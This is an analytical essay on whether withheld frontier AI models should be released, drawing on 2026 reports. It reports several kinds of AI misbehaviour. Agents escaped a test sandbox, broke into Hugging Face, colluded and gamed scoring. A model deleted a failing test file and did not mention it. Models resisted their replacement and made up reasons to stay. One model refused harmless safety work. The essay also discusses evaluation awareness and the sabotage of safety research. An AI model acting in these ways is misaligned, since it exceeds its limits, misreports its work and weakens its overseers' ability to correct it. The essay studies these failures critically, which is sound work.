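Even tests with better coverage would have another weakness, because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested rather than used for real. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, researchers can learn little from its good results about how it will treat customers, and they would have to watch it in real use to find out.

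Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which received an early version of the model before release. The institute had the model act as a research agent inside an AI company to see whether it would undermine safety research. When asked, the model could reliably tell the institute's evaluations from real deployment data. The institute also made synthetic copies of real tasks, and the model told the originals from the copies with 79% accuracy. Guessing would score 50% if originals and copies were equally common. The model's predecessor, Opus 4.7, scored 68%, and the withheld Mythos Preview also scored 79%.

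For the second measurement, Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 transcripts of its own sessions and asked how likely each was to be synthetic. Some were real coding sessions by Anthropic employees and others were tests. The model easily picked out fully simulated sessions but had more trouble with tests that continued a real employee's session on a working computer. Anthropic called the model's success at spotting simulated sessions concerning, because these sessions are the company's best tool for predicting behaviour in many high-stakes situations.

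Neither measurement shows that Opus 4.8 behaves worse when it believes a situation is real. The testers asked it to judge whether situations were real, and a model may be able to recognise a test without behaving differently. Without prompting, it mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.3% of the institute's main sabotage runs. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, its behaviour changed only modestly. However, Anthropic warned that a malicious model could easily pretend to be bad at telling tests from real use, so even a low score would provide limited reassurance.

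Evaluation awareness can be used to argue for release, but it also weakens the case that release is safe. If tests reveal little about real behaviour, the developer knows little about what it would be releasing. Real use also doesn't require a public release. For example, Opus 4.8 had the most trouble recognising tests that Anthropic built from its employees' own work. These tests drew only on coding sessions, though, so they can't show how a model would treat a frightened patient.

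### What the Hugging Face incident taught

One of the most serious failures yet recorded came to light in July 2026 without any release. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models when they got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company had only used internally, and says that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

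Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents were involved. The agents exchanged messages without permission and cooperated for days on ways to cheat the test's scoring.

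Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounted that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and most carried on anyway. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another refused to delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks" but kept using its illicit access. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

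Safety researchers can learn several things from this incident. The agents knew the limits and misbehaved anyway, so teaching a model its limits may not be enough. Some took other agents' misconduct as a reason to join in, which testing one agent at a time would miss. The incident also qualifies the worry about evaluation awareness, which is that models may behave well only because they think they are being tested. These agents were trying to beat a scorer, so they had good reason to think they were in a test, but they still behaved badly.

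More users would not have helped OpenAI see this coming, because internal use had already produced the evidence. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

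In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Adler compared the attack to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers. Transformer also reported that American state laws require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but set no minimum standard for doing so.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argued that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected what the agents were doing, which suggests that a released system may be supervised more closely than one in a laboratory. But a developer can use the same guardrails internally. When a test needs weaker ones to find out what a model can do, the developer can isolate the test more strictly. OpenAI has promised tighter isolation and more monitoring of its research systems, and it paused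 some training and delayed releases.

METR wants companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. This is the best support for the claim that researchers need access, but general release doesn't provide the kind of access they need. A paying customer could not have read the agents' reasoning or their messages to each other.

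The present arrangement still gives the developer a lot of control over outside investigations. Three people had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report, although METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. After a general release, researchers whom the company would never have invited can test the model's public behaviour. A withheld system does not get that scrutiny, so it needs more outside investigators with more time to compensate.

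### A model as the safety researcher

The claim that a withheld AI could do safety research itself now has some experimental support. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) examines whether Claude Opus 4.8 could find ways to train misbehaviour out of other models. Another version has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

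The study covered ten failures:

- *sycophancy*: giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- *jailbreaks*: complying with a harmful request in disguise
- *prompt injection*: obeying instructions hidden in a document or other data
- *power seeking*: taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage
- *deception*: stating something that the model has internally marked as false
- *hallucination*: making claims that a source doesn't support
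- *social bias*: letting someone's demographic group determine an answer
- *privacy violation*: revealing or misusing personal information
- *reward hacking*: exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- *concealing uncertainty*: answering confidently without knowing

For each failure, five copies of Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the copy trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. Each score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance the method had closed, so an improvement from 40% to 70% counted as half. The program combined these scores with a geometric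 mean, which falls to zero if performance on any benchmark fails to improve. It also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

Anthropic reported in its own summary that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

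To compare this with human work, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best automated method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted a single design and never saw how it performed, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and was partly due to luck. The size of the advantage also depends on whether averages or best methods are compared. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%, but Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct contest, and they suggest that models could find promising methods for people to refine.

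Anthropic had put Opus 4.8 on general release in May, but the experiment's design did not depend on that release. A developer also does not always need its strongest system for such work. In another experiment, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

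The study gives less support to the claim that a withheld AI could solve alignment if its makers let it try. Its agents worked on failures that people had already discovered and learned to measure. A new kind of failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Much alignment research has no such measure of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research of this kind could contain systematic errors that neither people nor models notice. Developers would then be confident that their next system was aligned when it wasn't, even if no model had tried to deceive them.

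A model might also sabotage safety research. Chen and colleagues' monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but some had tried to mislead the reviewer. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Opus 4.8 never began to undermine safety research unprompted. When testers gave it the beginning of such an attempt, it continued 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also partly refused a third of harmless safety research tasks. The institute urged caution about these results, but they suggest that a developer can't assume its more powerful, withheld system will be as dependable a researcher as the one it has released.

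### Which questions need release

Most of the research questions that a withheld system raises do not require general release:

| Research question | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Does the system exceed its instructions during long tasks, and which safeguards stop it? | Internal use, with close monitoring |
| Can it find remedies for failures that researchers already know how to measure? | Internal use |
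| Are the developer's own safety findings correct? | Restricted access for independent investigators, including to records of internal use |
| Does it fail at kinds of work that the developer's employees never do? | Restricted access for chosen organisations, such as hospitals |
| Does it do something dangerous in one conversation in a million? | Restricted access for thousands of testers, unless the failure depends on who is using it |
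| What will criminals try to do with it, and how often will they succeed? | General release |
| What happens to schools, workplaces and friendships when millions of people rely on it? | General release |

Even the last two questions may not require releasing this particular system. Developers can learn a lot about fraud or dependence from models that are already public, as long as the withheld system doesn't have abilities that would change the answer. If it does, they could release it in stages to a growing share of customers and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, which they could not do after publishing its weights. Staged release works for a failure like sycophancy, where OpenAI had days to notice and a day to reverse the update. It would work much less well for a model that could break into another company's systems before anyone had read the logs.

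## The argument that defenders are going without protection

A hospital with an undiscovered flaw in its records software is in danger today. If a withheld AI could find that flaw, each week without the AI leaves the hospital worse off. The defence argument is therefore about identifiable people who are harmed now by a refusal to release the AI, while the rival argument depends on what a competitor may do and the research argument on what researchers may learn.

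The argument's factual premise can also be true even if the AI is untrustworthy. A security engineer can reproduce a flaw without trusting whoever found it, whereas nobody can check a competitor's secret plans that way. But a confirmed flaw shows only that someone needs protection. The gatekeeper still has to ask whether the withheld system would protect people much better than their existing tools, and whether its release would help attackers more than defenders. Claude Mythos Preview is the best test case so far because Anthropic gave it to some defenders and withheld it from everyone else.

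### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff gave the model a program on an isolated computer and asked it to look for a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws and wrote a report. A second copy then judged whether the flaw was real and important. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes another flaw, which had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. Automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times without catching it.

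The bigger advance was in attack. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these exploits might have failed against a real user. Still, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into a complete attack. This ability was one of the main reasons Anthropic withheld the model from general release.

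Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general progress in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. A developer therefore can't easily remove the ability to hack without also weakening the ability to repair flaws.

Some experts doubt that defenders were missing much. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's advice partly supports him. Carlini and colleagues told defenders without access that public models such as Opus 4.6 could already find serious flaws almost everywhere. They said Mythos Preview's lead over those models was much wider in writing exploits. Defenders use exploits to prove that a flaw matters, but they mainly find and fix flaws. If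 both sides are roughly right, Mythos Preview was furthest ahead in writing exploits, the skill that attackers would value most.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a restricted-access programme. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

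Partners were to use the model to defend their own systems and open-source ones, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to publish what it had learned within 90 days.

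In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on just one partner could, in most cases, affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also gained access, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*.

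### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The partners quickly found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the count of verified flaws from April to July had reached at least 129,000 by October, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software had added 5,500. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reported that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations and that developers had released over 9,300 patches so far. One patch can repair several flaws, so these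 numbers don't show exactly what share had been fixed, but most of the flaws were probably still open.

The public record is more detailed for open-source software. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November, which cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Those that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
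| Those that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reports they had received. On 22 May, according to figures quoted on Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched just over three. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, though some reports will turn out to be mistaken. About 3,225 of the reports had gone straight to maintainers without review by an outside firm.

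Even the count of 629 fixes is in dispute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger. He also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. He had noticed a similar mismatch in September. Anthropic's dashboard includes fixes that maintainers shipped without replying to a report, which may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic hadn't responded to the magazine before the article appeared.

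The severity of the flaws is also uncertain. As of April, experts hired by Anthropic had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

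The backlog weakens the defence argument because it suggests that many defenders lack people more than they lack AI. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly to give them time to write patches. Businesses used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A weaker model may therefore protect more than a stronger one if its users can act on its findings sooner. Models can write patches too, and many Glasswing partners have used Mythos Preview for this, so wider access could relieve some of the shortage. But someone still has to check that a patch works and breaks nothing else.

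### What a head start is worth

An AI that finds security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Whether access to it helps defenders more depends partly on how fast they can patch flaws compared with how fast attackers can exploit them, and on how many defenders can act on what it finds. It also depends on whether attackers already have a comparable tool, because if they do, withholding the AI from defenders protects nobody.

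Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run. They compare AI models with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The researchers warn that attackers could gain more in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly. Restricted access is supposed to give defenders a head start during this period.

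Suppose that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws and that defenders with access can fix 50 a week, so they need 20 weeks. One unit of exposure is one unfixed flaw that attackers with a comparable tool can exploit for one week. If attackers get the tool on the same day as defenders, the number of unfixed flaws falls steadily from 1,000 to zero over 20 weeks, and total exposure is ½ × 1,000 × 20, or 10,000.

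If defenders get the tool eight weeks before attackers do, they fix 400 flaws in that time. The other 600 take them 12 more weeks, so exposure is ½ × 600 × 12, or 3,600. The head start lasts for 40% of the repair time but removes 64% of the exposure, because it covers the weeks when the most flaws are open. With a two-week head start, exposure would still be 8,100.

General release can do better than restricted access if it brings in enough extra help. Suppose it doubles the rate of repair to 100 flaws a week but gives attackers the tool immediately. Exposure is then 5,000, which is worse than restricted access with an eight-week head start but better than restricted access with a two-week one. The two policies tie when the head start is just under six weeks. But if release raised the rate only to 55 a week, because too few people can write and check patches, exposure would be about 9,100,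 and restricted access with even a one-week head start would be slightly better. For open-source software, the backlog on Anthropic's dashboard makes this smaller increase more plausible than a doubling.

The example assumes that all flaws are equally dangerous, that attackers can find every one of them at once, and that a patch protects everyone as soon as it exists. If users took three weeks to install each patch, an eight-week head start would effectively shrink to five, and exposure would rise from 3,600 to 5,625. Those three weeks may be especially dangerous, because attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was. Skilled researchers used to need days or weeks to turn that information into an exploit, and Mythos Preview could do it faster and without human help.

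How long the head start lasted depends on which attackers one has in mind. OpenAI had a comparable model on general release 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. Some partners had a longer head start because they had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. Attackers who wanted a model that nobody supervised had to wait for the open-weight developers, who were roughly four to seven months behind.

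### A public version with safeguards

Anthropic always intended to release models of this class once it could block their most dangerous uses. On 22 May it wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards, and on 2 June that it had not yet developed them. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Fable 5 used the same core model as Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems screened each request. SecurityBrief Asia reported that if a request involved offensive hacking, dangerous biology and chemistry, or large-scale copying of the model, these systems passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that defeats all the safeguards.

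Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check everyone's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explained. The government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

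Anthropic disagreed with the order. According to the blogger ypyl (2026), in *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access Following US Export*, it argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could find. A narrow bypass is consistent with the earlier tests, in which the testers had found no universal bypass but had not ruled out narrow ones. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. MLex reported that Mythos 5 was cleared for American organisations.

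The suspension took Mythos 5 away from defenders even though the reported bypass concerned Fable 5. Defenders could still use Anthropic's other models, but any estimate of the protection a release will bring should include the chance that misuse, or the fear of it, will end the release early. OpenAI's release plans also depended on Washington, which asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

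OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but kept its most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. Other customers lacked only those functions, whereas ordinary customers couldn't use Mythos Preview at all when Anthropic withheld it, even for work unrelated to security. An AI that used the defence argument to demand wider access to Astra's restricted functions would have to identify defenders outside the group of testers who needed them, and explain why OpenAI couldn't add those defenders to the group.

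### The defenders left out

If particular people need protection, a developer can give the system to them without also giving it to their attackers. This is the main reply to the defence argument in general. Glasswing shows that a company can provide this selective access within weeks, and that large organisations can use it to find and fix many flaws.

The reply is less convincing for small defenders. The launch partners were all based in the United States, and most were very large. No British company joined until BT did in June, according to Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. The data company HaystackID complained in a newsletter that defenders outside the programme "inherit the threat model without the tool". Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most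 advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations.

It made sense to start with large firms because when Microsoft or the Linux developers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. A small clinic can therefore be safer without using the AI. But an update to Windows won't repair software that the clinic commissioned for itself or correct a badly configured server. It also doesn't help much if the clinic has nobody to install updates, though access to an advanced AI might not help then either.

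In October, six months after the launch, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) described them:

- *Defense Access* covers the investigation of attacks, analysis of malicious software and checking of flaws. Small security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws may qualify, and Anthropic aims to answer within days.
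- *Red Team Access* adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Reviews may take a few weeks, and individuals can't apply.
- *Specialized Access* is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews them together with the US government.

Anthropic tested how much each tier blocks by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage hacking challenges five times each. Without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they intervened in 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they intervened in none, and 34 succeeded. A developer can therefore give many more defenders access to a model while still blocking most attempts to use it for attacks. But four successes in 50 would matter if a criminal obtained access and could keep trying. The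 test also included only attacks, so it didn't measure how much legitimate defensive work the safeguards block.

More members also mean more people who could misuse the system or let someone else in. If each member organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking its access in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with 50 members, 63% with 200, and close to certain with thousands. A stolen list of unpatched flaws could be almost as useful to an attacker as the AI itself.

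Developers can limit the damage. Anthropic generally requires members of the new programme to let it keep records of their use so that it can look for misuse, and it can cut off an account. It can't recall a list of flaws that has already leaked. But leaks are a weak reason to prefer general release, which lets attackers use the system without stealing it. Leaks count in favour of release only if attackers already have the system while many defenders are still waiting for it, and even then it might be enough to admit those defenders to the programme.

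### Medicine and biology

A withheld AI could make the same argument about medicine, with patients in place of hospitals' computer networks. The patients are just as real, but help would take longer to reach them, because a drug that an AI proposes today still needs laboratory work and years of trials. If the drug would eventually save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it by a month could mean about 800 more deaths. But withholding the AI for a month delays the drug only if the trials could otherwise have started sooner.

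Defence in biology is also slower than in software. A company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine against a new pathogen has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, so a short head start would help defenders little. Drug research needs laboratories and trained staff, so the people who could use a withheld system are fewer and easier to identify than those who defend computers, which favours restricted access. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned a separate programme to give approved researchers the model without its biology safeguards.

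## What the argument is worth when the AI itself makes it

The hospitals in the defence argument have the same software flaws whoever points them out, and a competitor's launch date doesn't depend on who predicts it. But all three arguments also assume that the withheld AI is safe enough to release. That is usually in doubt, since a gatekeeper sure of it would have much less reason to withhold the system.

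Each argument therefore has some premises about the world and others about the AI:

| Argument | Premises about the world | Premises about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | A competitor will soon release a comparable system, and its users would switch to this one | This AI would do less harm than the competitor's |
| Research | Some failures appear only when many people use a system | This AI's failures would be mild enough to notice and reverse |
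| Defence | Defenders have serious flaws that their existing tools miss | This AI would help defenders more than attackers, and would not itself do harm |

People can check the premises about the world without trusting the AI, for example by asking customers what they would buy. The premises about the AI are harder to check. Tests provide some evidence, though a model may recognise that it is being tested. The AI's own assurance adds little because an unsafe system could give the same one.

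### What the argument reveals about the AI

Suppose that a gatekeeper thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI is safe, and the AI then argues for its release. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability:

P(safe, given the argument) = 0.9 × a / (0.9 × a + 0.1 × b)

Here a is the chance that a safe AI would make the argument, and b is the chance that an unsafe one would. If the two are equal, they cancel out and the answer is still 90%. It falls to about 82% if unsafe systems make the argument twice as often as safe ones, and rises to about 95% if safe systems make it twice as often. For the answer to reach 99%, a safe AI would have to be eleven times as likely as an unsafe one to make the argument.

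There is little reason to expect a ratio anywhere near that high. Any system that has read the news about AI companies can make the argument about rivals. An AI with harmful aims could probably pursue them more easily with more users and more access, so it would have a reason to argue for release whatever the facts were. But some unsafe systems are merely careless or unreliable, and these might argue for release about as often as safe ones do. A harmful system might also keep quiet to avoid suspicion. The true ratio is unknown, but the argument is more likely to lower the gatekeeper's confidence in the AI than to raise it much.

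The argument can still be informative about rivals. Suppose the gatekeeper is 90% confident that the AI is safe and thinks there is an even chance that the facts about rivals favour release. A safe AI would argue for release only if the facts favoured it, while an unsafe AI would argue for release either way. Hearing the argument should raise her confidence that the facts favour release from 50% to 91% and lower her confidence that the AI is safe from 90% to 82%. If she then investigates and finds that the facts do favour release, her confidence that the AI is safe returns to its original 90%, because a safe AI would also have argued for release in that case.

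The remaining 10% chance that the AI is unsafe can be enough to rule out release. Suppose that the developer's system would do 1 unit of harm if it is safe and 100 if it is not. The expected harm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9. If the rival's system would do 10 units of harm, the developer should hold back, even if the rival is certain to release and the developer's own release would prevent all of that harm. If the developer were 97% confident that its system was safe, the expected harm would be about 4, and release would clearly be better on the same assumptions. Better evidence of safety, unlike better evidence about rivals, could therefore reverse the decision in this example.

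### What an interested source can convey

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a more general version of this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). One party has information, the other makes the decision, and they want slightly different things. Economists call the informed party's advice *cheap talk* if that party loses nothing by giving it and nobody can verify it.

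Their best-known example can be restated using a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (release to everyone). The gatekeeper considers every point equally likely to be the best one for her. The AI knows which point is best for her, but it would always prefer a release that was 0.1 wider. If she believed the exact figures it gave her, the AI would add 0.1 to them. She would learn to subtract 0.1, the AI would add more, and exact figures would become useless.

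A rough report can still be credible. The AI can truthfully report whether the best point is below or above 0.3, and the gatekeeper will choose the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the best point is exactly 0.3, the AI would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so it gains nothing by misreporting. But if the AI wants a release wider by 0.25 or more, no report is credible.

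Crawford and Sobel assume that the decision-maker knows how far the adviser's wishes differ from her own. The gatekeeper of a withheld AI doesn't know how far the AI's wishes differ from hers, and they may not differ at all if the AI is safe. Still, advice carries less information as interests diverge, and if an AI would recommend general release in any circumstances, its recommendation carries no information.

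People can check premises about the world, so an AI that wants to be believed has a reason not to lie about rivals or software flaws. But it can choose which facts to mention. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom modelled a salesman who can leave out facts about his product but can't lie about them. Buyers assume that whatever he leaves out is unfavourable, so he does better to reveal fairly good facts than to let buyers assume the worst, and in the end he has to reveal everything.

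This works only if the buyers know what the salesman could have told them. A gatekeeper may not know how many analyses an AI ran before it wrote its memo. Suppose the AI runs ten, and the evidence is so evenly balanced that each is equally likely to come out for or against release. About 95% of the time, at least three will come out in favour. A memo that cites three independent analyses in favour of release would then be accurate but provide almost no evidence for it.

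Models already leave out inconvenient facts in more ordinary work. Anthropic described a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file. It then reported, truthfully, that all five tests passed, but did not mention the deletion.

### Whether the source should matter

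One objection is that if a rival really will release a worse system, and releasing this one would prevent more harm than it caused, then the developer should release it, no matter who pointed this out. Rejecting a sound argument because an interested party made it is a well-known fallacy.

The reply is right, but it helps the gatekeeper only with premises she has confirmed. If she has confirmed all of them, including that the AI is safe enough, she relies on the AI only for having thought of the argument. Otherwise she is relying partly on its testimony, and the source of testimony matters. People ordinarily treat advice this way. A car buyer can accept a dealer's correct point about fuel economy and still want an independent mechanic to look at the engine.

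An argument whose premises are all true can also mislead by leaving out a relevant fact. In April 2026, an AI could have accurately told Anthropic that OpenAI would soon match Mythos Preview, but left out that attackers would have little reason to switch models. Anthropic would have had to think of that point itself.

An argument is also hard to judge when the AI making it is better at arguing than the people judging it. If the mistakes in bad arguments are usually easy to find, failing to find one is good evidence that there isn't one. It is much weaker evidence if the AI can write an equally convincing case for the opposite conclusion.

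### Models that judge their own replacement

Nobody has measured how often safe and unsafe systems argue for release. There is better evidence on whether models judge the same decision differently when they have a stake in it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 decisions about whether a company should upgrade its AI.

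Each scenario gave two systems' scores on three to five standard tests of skills such as coding or mathematics. The proposed replacement always had the higher average score, by less than two percentage points in about half of the scenarios and by up to five in the rest. Each model judged every scenario twice, with the same test scores both times. It was told in one version that it was the deployed system and might be replaced, and in the other that it was the proposed replacement.

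A company might reasonably keep an old system if the new one is only slightly better, because switching has costs. But a model that weighs only the scores and these costs should give the same answer whether it is the old system or the new one. The researchers measured each model's *self-preservation rate*, which is how often it recommended both keeping the old system when it was the old one and installing the new system when it was the new one. A model that chose at random would score 25%.

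| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| grok-4-fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 61.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. Random answers can't explain this, because they would produce just as many reversals in the opposite direction, with the model arguing against itself in both roles. Migliarini and colleagues gave a full breakdown for six models, and in five of them these opposite reversals made up at most 1% of cases.

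The sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, argued against itself in about 24% of cases, so its low score doesn't show that it judged impartially. In a further test with real model names and published results, Sonnet 4.5 played the deployed system and agreed to almost any replacement, including one with weaker results. In the same role, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Sonnet 4.5 had the stronger results.

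The models argued like Milgrom's salesman, except that they also made things up. In the deployed role, they often cited switching costs or proven reliability, which the prompt had not mentioned. One model acknowledged in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four tests, then wrote: "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention." In the replacement role, the same models dismissed such costs and called small gains a "critical competitive advantage". That appeal to competition is the closest the experiment came to the rival argument, but it concerned the company's commercial success rather than the danger from a less safe competitor. The researchers identified the pattern in these explanations by reading the answers and did not count how often it occurred.

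More reasoning before the answer usually reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% with low reasoning effort to 37.9% with high effort. For Qwen3-8B, it was 85.6% with reasoning off and 41.6% with it on. But GPT-5.2-Chat, which the researchers classed as a reasoning model, still reversed in most cases.

To find out which role caused the inconsistency, Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the scenarios as outsiders with no stake. gpt-oss-20b agreed with its neutral verdict in 81% of scenarios when it played the replacement, but in only 51% when it played the deployed system. The difference was larger for the version of Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning, at about 87% and 32%. So the bias came mainly from deployed systems resisting replacement.

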